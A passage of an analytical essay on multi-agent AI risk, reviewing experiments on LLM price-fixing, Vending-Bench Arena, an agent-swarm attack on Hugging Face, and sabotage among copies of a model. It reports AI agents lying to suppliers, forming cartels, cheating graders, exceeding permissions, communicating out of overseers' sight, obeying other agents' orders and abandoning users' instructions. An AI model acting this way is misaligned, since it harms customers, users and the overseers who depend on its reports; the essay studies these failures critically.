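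Suppose, using invented numbers, that a subagent loses 1 point when it checks an instruction before following it and 50 points when it follows a bad instruction. Checking raises its expected score only if more than 2% of instructions are bad. If every instruction in training comes from a competent director working on the same task, none of them are bad, so the subagent learns to skip the check. Skipping it does no harm until the subagent receives a message from an agent that has no right to give it orders.

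A shared reward also has a practical drawback, because an idle agent earns as much as one that did all the work. A developer may therefore prefer to reward agent i for the difference it made,

$$D_i = R(\text{whole group}) - R(\text{group without } i),$$

where R is the quality of the group's result. To measure this exactly, the developer would have to run the task again without each agent in turn. It is much cheaper to have a grader read the record of the work and estimate who contributed what, but then an agent can raise its reward by improving the record. If an hour of real work adds 10 points to its estimated contribution, and an hour spent presenting a colleague's findings as its own adds 15, training will favour the second. Anderson expects free-riding, false claims of credit, and agents that obscure their work so that others can't take it. That seems plausible, but Anderson gives no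 example of a model that learned these habits in this way.

An agent trained on a competitive reward may gain by making its rivals do worse as well as by doing better itself. Anderson expects this to teach deception, exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. There is more evidence for this prediction. In Piche and colleagues' coin game, for example, a model trained on its own reward learned to lie about the rules to a larger model that believed it.

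### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how learning to win over an audience affects a model's honesty. (Moloch is the writer Scott Alexander's name for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.) Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

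The audience was 20 fictional people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the messages. El and Zou tried two ways of training models on these responses. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two versions of a message and trains on the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. They tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

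In El and Zou's headline results, sales rose 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, vote share rose 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These percentages need some unpacking. "6.3% more sales" means that the audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, when 50% would be a tie. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28 misleading pitches in a hundred to 2.60, or about one extra in 300. The table shows the absolute rates before and after training with text feedback:

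| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

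Two of the headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation comes from Llama with text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9%. For elections, the vote gain comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and training method.

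Harmful content still rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, so the effect is probably real, but the increases don't match the gains in success very closely. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1% with rejection fine-tuning, yet its pitches sold almost no better. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

The measurements are also less precise than the decimals suggest. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and agreed with 88. For misrepresentation, they checked only ten of the pitches that GPT-4o had passed, too few to detect an error rate of 1 or 2%. That rate would be as large as the changes in the sales results, but would matter less if it were the same for the old and new pitches.

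### Competition, or the pursuit of approval?

No rival was learning during El and Zou's training, although they blame market competition for the results. The audience compared two versions from the same model, and the audience never changed. Each model was therefore a single agent in a stationary environment, in the terms used for stochastic games.

Suppose each message m has some appeal u(m), and the audience prefers it to another message m′ with probability

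$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(m)-u(m'))}}.$$

A model wins more often by raising u(m), whatever the other message is. It would learn the same thing if readers rated one message at a time and training rewarded high ratings. The audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions they were based on, so it couldn't tell that a model had invented the detail that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone". The invention would have been just as useful without a competing pitch.

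So the most likely explanation is that the models learned to please readers who couldn't check the facts. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and that comparison can't distinguish this effect from the effect of competition. A better test would be to train one group of models on ratings of single messages and another against rivals that are also learning, then compare the two groups' honesty.

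Competition probably matters more for how far companies take this. In the formula, two equally appealing sellers each win half the time. If one raises its appeal by 1, the other's share drops to 27%, even though its own pitch hasn't changed. A seller without rivals can stop at an honest pitch that sells well enough, but one losing sales to a rival has to make its pitch more appealing. However, rivals have a reason to expose false claims, and El and Zou point out that real customers might recognise and penalise such claims. Neither could happen in their experiment.

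### Running a vending machine against rivals

The start-up Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a test that gives a model $500 and a simulated year to operate a vending-machine business. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. According to TechFeed, the models have human names, which hide which model each rival is but not the fact that it is an AI system. Each model's score is its own final bank balance, so this is a mixed-motive game. The models can take customers from each other by cutting prices, but they can all earn more if they agree to keep prices high, although such an agreement would usually be illegal in a real market.

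The Arena tests models without training them, so it shows habits they have already learned. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price cartel. According to Inc., the rivals were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 also got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. At the end of the year, Opus 4.6 listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies.

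Claude Opus 4.7 behaved in much the same way in April. It also lost to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Both models had to earn as much as they could, so the task alone doesn't explain why only Opus 4.7 lied.

Anthropic attributed the behaviour to two parts of Claude's training, one specific to business and one meant to make it resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that the company removed both for Opus 4.8 and that the behaviour then "disappeared". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), however, reports that the earlier deception and power-seeking were absent but that the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one case it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also threatened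 rivals with a price war if they broke the agreement.

Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. One would expect a model to lose more money to fraud without the training against hostile agents, and Anthropic agreed that removing it was part of the problem. But Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and kept rewriting its notes. Andon Labs suspects that it reasoned for so long that it kept running out of memory, because a lower reasoning setting improved its results considerably, though they were still worse than Opus 4.7's.

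### The habit returns

In June, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 and found the deception and power-seeking again. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

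Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Models in these tests often know that no real customer will suffer, and Fable 5 used this to excuse its conduct. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud in the simulation, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does the most harm.

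In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic described it as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed. In the Arena, it invented competitors' quotes, and it proposed or joined price agreements after recognising that they might violate US antitrust law. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for the GPT model and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across six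 runs. Both descriptions of Opus 5 could be accurate, since a model can be honest in most situations and still lie to a supplier when doing so saves money.

The episode is decent evidence that training against hostile agents can make a model hostile, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because Anthropic changed more than those two parts of the training between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that honesty improved across the board, especially when the model acted as an agent. The conduct returned in Fable 5, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic had restored the old training or the habit came from somewhere else. To find out, the company would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in those two parts of their training.

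A model doesn't seem to need the bad habits to succeed. In each Arena comparison from April to July, a GPT model finished ahead of the newest Claude. GPT-5.5 did so three times, apparently without joining a cartel. Fable 5 finished behind even the gullible Opus 4.8. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead of Opus 5, with about $7,400 to $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two truces, so it must have agreed to at least those two.

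### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far involved agents that OpenAI never meant to work together. In July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found each other on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for answers to the test there. They broke into parts of the site's production systems and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

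*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reports that outside investigators found several active communication channels, used by separate agents that had formed large teams. One of the investigators had earlier read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and assumed this was a garbled description of something more ordinary.

The agents divided up the work, with some looking for weaknesses, some looking for passwords, and others coordinating the rest. Axios reports that the agent that set up the board was running out of its computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more, which then assigned jobs to the others. This looks a lot like the director and subagent roles that OpenAI's models learn in training. But the group was far from perfectly organised, and some agents blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

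OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

### How training contributed

OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to training. On 12 May, an agent was missing a file it needed and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes, and they eventually wrote their own. The research model behind most of the July attack was trained while this first message board existed. OpenAI cleared the board in early July without realising its significance, and agents running that model built a new one within days.

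OpenAI believes that the behaviour began when models generalised from training with the official collaboration tool. That training taught models that working with other agents is useful, and in rare cases they kept doing so when the tool was switched off. Some were then rewarded for it, which reinforced the behaviour. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

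This account is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have checked it. The research groups METR (2026) and Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating the incident, without payment, but their investigation did not cover the earlier events in training. A simpler explanation is that communicating earns a higher reward when one agent is stuck and another has the answer, so a model could learn to do it without ever having used the collaboration tool. OpenAI could test this by repeating some of the training without the tool.

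Anderson thinks the simpler explanation would be more worrying. Developers can change subagent training if it is to blame, but any training that rewards results could teach agents that a secret partner is useful. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs through public code repositories. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but the company hasn't confirmed it.

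The link between subagent training and the adoption of other agents' goals is weaker. Anderson writes that OpenAI considers this training an important reason why agents deferred to each other, but the company's account of 26 August makes the connection only for communication. The agents' conduct is still consistent with such a link. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. It didn't check whether the sender had any right to give the order, which a subagent has little reason to learn to do.

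### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

Multi-agent training wasn't the only cause and may not have been the main one, since OpenAI calls cheating a primary driver. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward for it. Attempts to find hidden files or test the limits of the system became more common over the same run.

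Many of the tasks in July may also have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to join in. Most of the agents had already got an answer by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so days of further hacking did not raise their scores.

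OpenAI had also run the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning didn't cover this test. If OpenAI had been running the monitoring system it had in August, the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

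The hundredfold drop came without retraining the model, so the same learned habits can evidently lead to very different conduct depending on the instructions. But OpenAI measured the drop after the incident, on tasks like those that caused it, so the figure may be too optimistic for situations nobody has thought to test.

### Agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. One called the activity there "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another asked the group to approve or veto its plan to email a dataset's owner for access, and was told not to send the email. According to OpenAI, a few agents took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. This contradicts Anderson, who wrote on the day OpenAI published its findings that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group.

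About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack, although this doesn't mean that all of them refused. The 1,200 were also not a random sample. Anderson suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents there may have been easy to persuade. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how a typical agent would respond to the same messages.

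### OpenAI's new training

As part of its response, OpenAI now grades how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and rewards it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to stay within their original task and permissions when peers try to persuade them otherwise. It monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing.

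Rewarding an agent for stopping can lead it to abandon many difficult tasks that it could sometimes have solved. If solving a task earns 1 and stopping earns 0.3, the agent does best to stop whenever its chance of success is below 30%. OpenAI can avoid this by rewarding stops only when the task is broken, but then it has to know which tasks are broken, and it didn't know this for the 198 tasks that no model had solved.

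Teaching a model to distrust other agents carries a risk, because Anthropic blamed training against hostile agents for some of Claude's conduct in the Arena. Teaching distrust needn't have the same effect, since developers can reward a model for ignoring an unauthorised order without rewarding it for exploiting the agent that sent it. If the reward also depends on beating that agent, as it might in a simulated market, the model may learn to do both. OpenAI will also have to preserve useful cooperation, because a subagent that questions every legitimate instruction is of little use.

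Anderson doubts that adding graders will be enough as long as the bad behaviour still earns a high reward. Suppose help from an unauthorised partner adds 1 point, and getting caught subtracts 5. If the grader catches 90% of ordinary cases, such help loses 3.5 points on average, so training discourages it. But if the grader catches a subtler kind only 10% of the time, that kind gains 0.5 points on average, so training encourages it.

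## Conflict and collusion among deployed agents

Agents can do harm both by failing to cooperate and by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when the two driving models blocked the ambulance. In a mixed-motive setting, they count as conflict every outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Conflict therefore includes wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing, since every boat would catch more in the long run if they all held back.

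In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a conflict because both players could earn 3 instead of 1 by cooperating. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier because every other outcome gives the defector less. The definition is based on waste, not unfairness, so one agent can completely exploit another without being in conflict with it.

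Collusion has no agreed definition, but it generally means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Hammond and colleagues apply the word to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, because it can be hard to say whether a simple trading program intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. Collusion can also happen outside markets. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learned to approve each other's work without the required evidence, and a training method that nearly eliminated this behavior.

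Whether cooperation is good depends on who it harms. Two shops that end a price war resolve their conflict, but their customers then pay higher prices. A developer who wants cooperative agents therefore has to decide who they should cooperate with, and who may be made worse off as a result.

### When cooperation has to be learned

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects in a single move. In most real conflicts, an agent has to learn how to do either over many steps, and one may be harder to learn than the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model that includes this difficulty.

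They start from four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation worthwhile. The last gives players a reason to defect anyway, which is greed if T > R and fear if P > S. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while the stag hunt has only fear.

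A sequential social dilemma extends a matrix-game social dilemma from single moves to whole policies. Researchers train agents in a stochastic game, sort the resulting policies into cooperative and defecting ones, and play them against each other. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the average returns satisfy the inequalities that define the matrix-game version.

Leibo and colleagues studied two such games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back. Each can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a time. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves all the apples to the shooter. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer, and fired less when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and they earn more if both are nearby when one catches it.

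Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A payoff table doesn't show these differences in difficulty, and the two games can have the same kind of table. If the explanation is right, whether more capable agents get along better depends on the environment.

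More patient agents defected more in both games, which seems to contradict the earlier result that a patient agent does best by cooperating with tit-for-tat. One reason for the difference is that removing a rival in Gathering gives up some reward now for more apples later. Another is that the agents were small networks that treated each other as part of the environment, so they didn't account for how a rival might learn to respond.

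Language models have also had trouble managing shared resources. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. All 15 are now old.

### A flooded job queue

In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Anthropic gives figures only for that run, so others may have been less extreme.

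An agent can increase its share of places by doing this. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks among the requests at random, so each agent gets 10% of the places. If one switches to 30 requests a second, its share rises to 77%. If all ten switch, each is back to 10%, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. This is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, even though no agent attacked another.

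Anthropic puts more weight on how alike the agents are. Copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so if one chooses badly, the others are likely to as well. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to collaborate. The operator of the queue could also limit each agent to one request a second. This limit wouldn't require the agents to collaborate, but the operator would need to stop one agent from posing as several.

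### Three agents and one program

Anthropic also put copies of a model in direct conflict. Three copies, each on its own virtual machine, had to convert the same Python program on a shared fourth machine, each into a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched the agents for four hours.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and started to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

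Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The rest never settled. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do.

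The 98% figure describes how the conflicts ended, but the agents usually fought before reaching that outcome. In some episodes, a Mythos model locked the others out before it reversed course and agreed to a truce. On a company's real servers, a lockout like this might cause damage before any truce was reached. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take this kind of forceful action more quickly.

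The truces also varied in quality. In many successful ones, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

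The three instructions were incompatible, so at least two had to fail. But no user had agreed to settle the matter by a contest, and a user may want a particular language for reasons other than speed, such as having no staff who know Rust. The agents cooperated with each other against their users' interests, which comes close to collusion. Asking a person avoids this problem. Anthropic doesn't say how many truces were of each kind.

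The experiment made conflict unavoidable, so it can't show how often agents face conflict in ordinary use. However, Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the test.

### Why high prices can last

In markets, the usual worry is that agents will cooperate at buyers' expense. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. Each of 100 buyers will pay up to 20 for one unit and buys from whichever seller is cheaper. If both sellers charge 20, they split the buyers and earn 500 each per round. If one cuts its price to 19, it gets all the buyers and earns 900.

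Undercutting pays if there is only one round. But suppose the other seller responds by charging 10 from then on, so that neither earns anything again. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the price at 20 is worth 500/(1 − γ), and undercutting is worth 900 once. The high price holds if

$$\frac{500}{1-\gamma} \ge 900, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \gamma \ge \frac{4}{9}.$$

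This works even if the sellers don't communicate, as long as each expects the other to respond this way. Together they earn 1,000 a round, all of it from buyers who could each have paid 10 less.

High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share and has more to gain by taking the whole market. With five sellers, γ has to be at least 0.78. High prices are also harder to sustain when undercutting is hard to spot. With two sellers, γ has to be at least 0.76 if each takes three rounds to notice that the other has undercut it.

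Programs that change prices every hour easily meet these conditions, because a company hardly discounts money it will earn an hour later. But the calculation shows only that high prices can last. Always charging 10 is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium learning programs will reach.

### Programs that learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, which is the equilibrium price of a single round. They also learned to punish price cuts. After one program cut its price, prices stayed low for a period and then gradually rose again. This punishment is milder than a grim trigger, which is permanent, but it still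 discourages undercutting. The result held when sellers had different costs, faced different demand, or were more numerous.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In the 2020 version of the study, they found that where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software but stayed the same if only one had. Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins.

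Better demand prediction alone can't easily explain that pattern, because it should also benefit stations without competitors. The pattern fits the idea that the software weakens competition. But the study infers from stations' prices what software they use, so it can't show whether the programs learned to punish undercutting or were programmed to match a rival's price.

### Language models as sellers

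In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in a market closely based on Calvano and colleagues'. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to make as much profit as possible in the long run, and they didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

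Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One included a statement that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more, and the other repeated that profit was the goal. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions but higher with the second, and profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

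The agents' notes suggested that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this concern affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and fell by a similar amount when the sentence was about undercutting instead.

The agents punished each other only weakly. With the instructions that led to higher prices, a competitor's $1 price cut was associated with the agent's own cut of about 10 cents in the next round, growing to about 20 cents if the competitor's lower price lasted. With the other instructions, the first response was about 2 cents. The high prices may therefore have resulted more from the agents' reluctance to start a price war than from what would have happened in one.

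Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2. They also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the answer was no. A seller who asks this in good faith could be reassured and still end up with a program that keeps prices high.

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit and paid the same wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The models in Vending-Bench Arena similarly fixed prices by email.

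Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. But identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers of the same product can also end up at the same price, close to cost. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how far above 10 the matched prices were, and Anthropic doesn't report that.

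### Is it slow, fragile or an accident?

Critics have doubted that simulations like Calvano and colleagues' can tell us much about real markets, partly because the programs needed about a million rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, that would take more than a century. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains that learning is slow because Q-learning has to try each price many times in each situation. While a program is trying prices at random, its rival has no reason to cooperate, because the program can't punish undercutting with random prices.

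Frick tested a more modern learning algorithm that, when it tries a price, also learns about similar prices. It could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly changes. In 36% of the cases tested, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the others, a price cut typically raised profit, but only by hundredths of a percent.

The complaint about speed largely doesn't apply to language models. GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 rounds, which is less than two weeks of hourly price changes, and needed no special training. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) raises another objection, that there is little evidence that sellers make much use of Q-learning. This objection is also weaker for language models. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, though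 this doesn't show that those tools behave like the agents in their experiment.

The high prices could also be an accident of how the programs learn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier work on two identical programs with no randomness, which always try the same price at the same time. In the example above, if both try a price of 19, each still sells to 50 buyers and earns 450 instead of 500. Both learn that a lower price earns less, and neither learns that it could have earned 900 by undercutting alone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners keep charging high prices once they stop experimenting.

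If this is what happened, the programs didn't collude in the ordinary sense. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work distinguishes high prices from collusion for this reason. Buyers pay the same either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy. A regulator could bring down accidentally high prices by making the programs experiment more, but a program that punishes price cuts might respond with a price war and then return to high prices.

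The best-supported objection is that algorithmic collusion is fragile. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which high prices gave way to competitive ones once the programs met opponents they hadn't trained with. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models, mostly DeepSeek-R1, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

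| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one adaptive Q-learner | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

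Most of this fits the theory that sellers find it harder to keep prices high when one is impatient, when one can't see the other's prices, or when there are many of them. The rise to 36% with three sellers doesn't fit, and Keppo and colleagues found that three sellers took longer to settle than two. A difference in model size didn't help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

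These results suggest that collusion is less likely when every seller uses a different program, but many sellers may end up using the same few models. They also suggest that authorities could reduce collusion by restricting data-sharing between competitors, because sellers that can't see their rivals' private data find it harder to detect undercutting. This wouldn't help when prices are public, as they were on Anthropic's listings board.

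The newest evidence suggests that how a company sets up an agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers, as in the worked example. They first paired seven ordinary learning algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price.

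They then tried two ways of using a language model. In one, the model received the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high. In the other, the model received a summary of its own results and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to use each price. Two of those agents moved towards the competitive price. In some markets with different setups, one agent posted a high price and the other charged slightly less. This left both prices above cost, though the agents had no stable agreement.

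A regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices. Nobody yet knows how common the high-price setup is among real sellers. Keppo and colleagues say that companies have used language models for pricing too recently to produce much public data. The German petrol study therefore remains the strongest evidence from outside a laboratory, though it covers older software.

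### Fast systems reacting to each other

Agents can also cause trouble without conflict or collusion, just by reacting to each other. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple programs on Amazon that ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million in 2011. To use invented percentages, suppose one program always charges 1% less than the other, and the other always charges 25% more than the first. Each time both update, prices rise by about 24%, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds of updates. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

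The same kind of loop can do real damage in a financial market. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. High-frequency trading programs were buying and selling so quickly that trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that these programs didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

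The danger may grow if a few AI models make decisions for many traders, because their agents could all try to sell at once, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiment all flooded the queue. An exchange can respond by halting trading for everyone, as happened briefly during the flash crash, to give people time to work out what is happening. The textbook sellers had no exchange to stop them, so their programs could have kept raising the price until somebody noticed.

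## Whether making each system safe is enough

Suppose two AI agents share a server, and each follows a rule to use at most 60% of the server's capacity. Either agent alone leaves at least 40% unused. If both take their full 60%, they demand 120% and the server fails. Neither agent broke its rule, and each would have passed a safety test on its own.

Researchers describe this by saying that safety doesn't compose, meaning that a group can lack a safety property that every member has. The argument that it isn't enough to make each system safe has four premises:

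1. Developers show that a system is safe under particular conditions, usually alone or with co-players they chose.
2. In deployment, the result depends on what all the agents do together.
3. Some combinations of individually acceptable behaviour have unacceptable results.
4. Neither the agents nor anyone else reliably notices and prevents those combinations.

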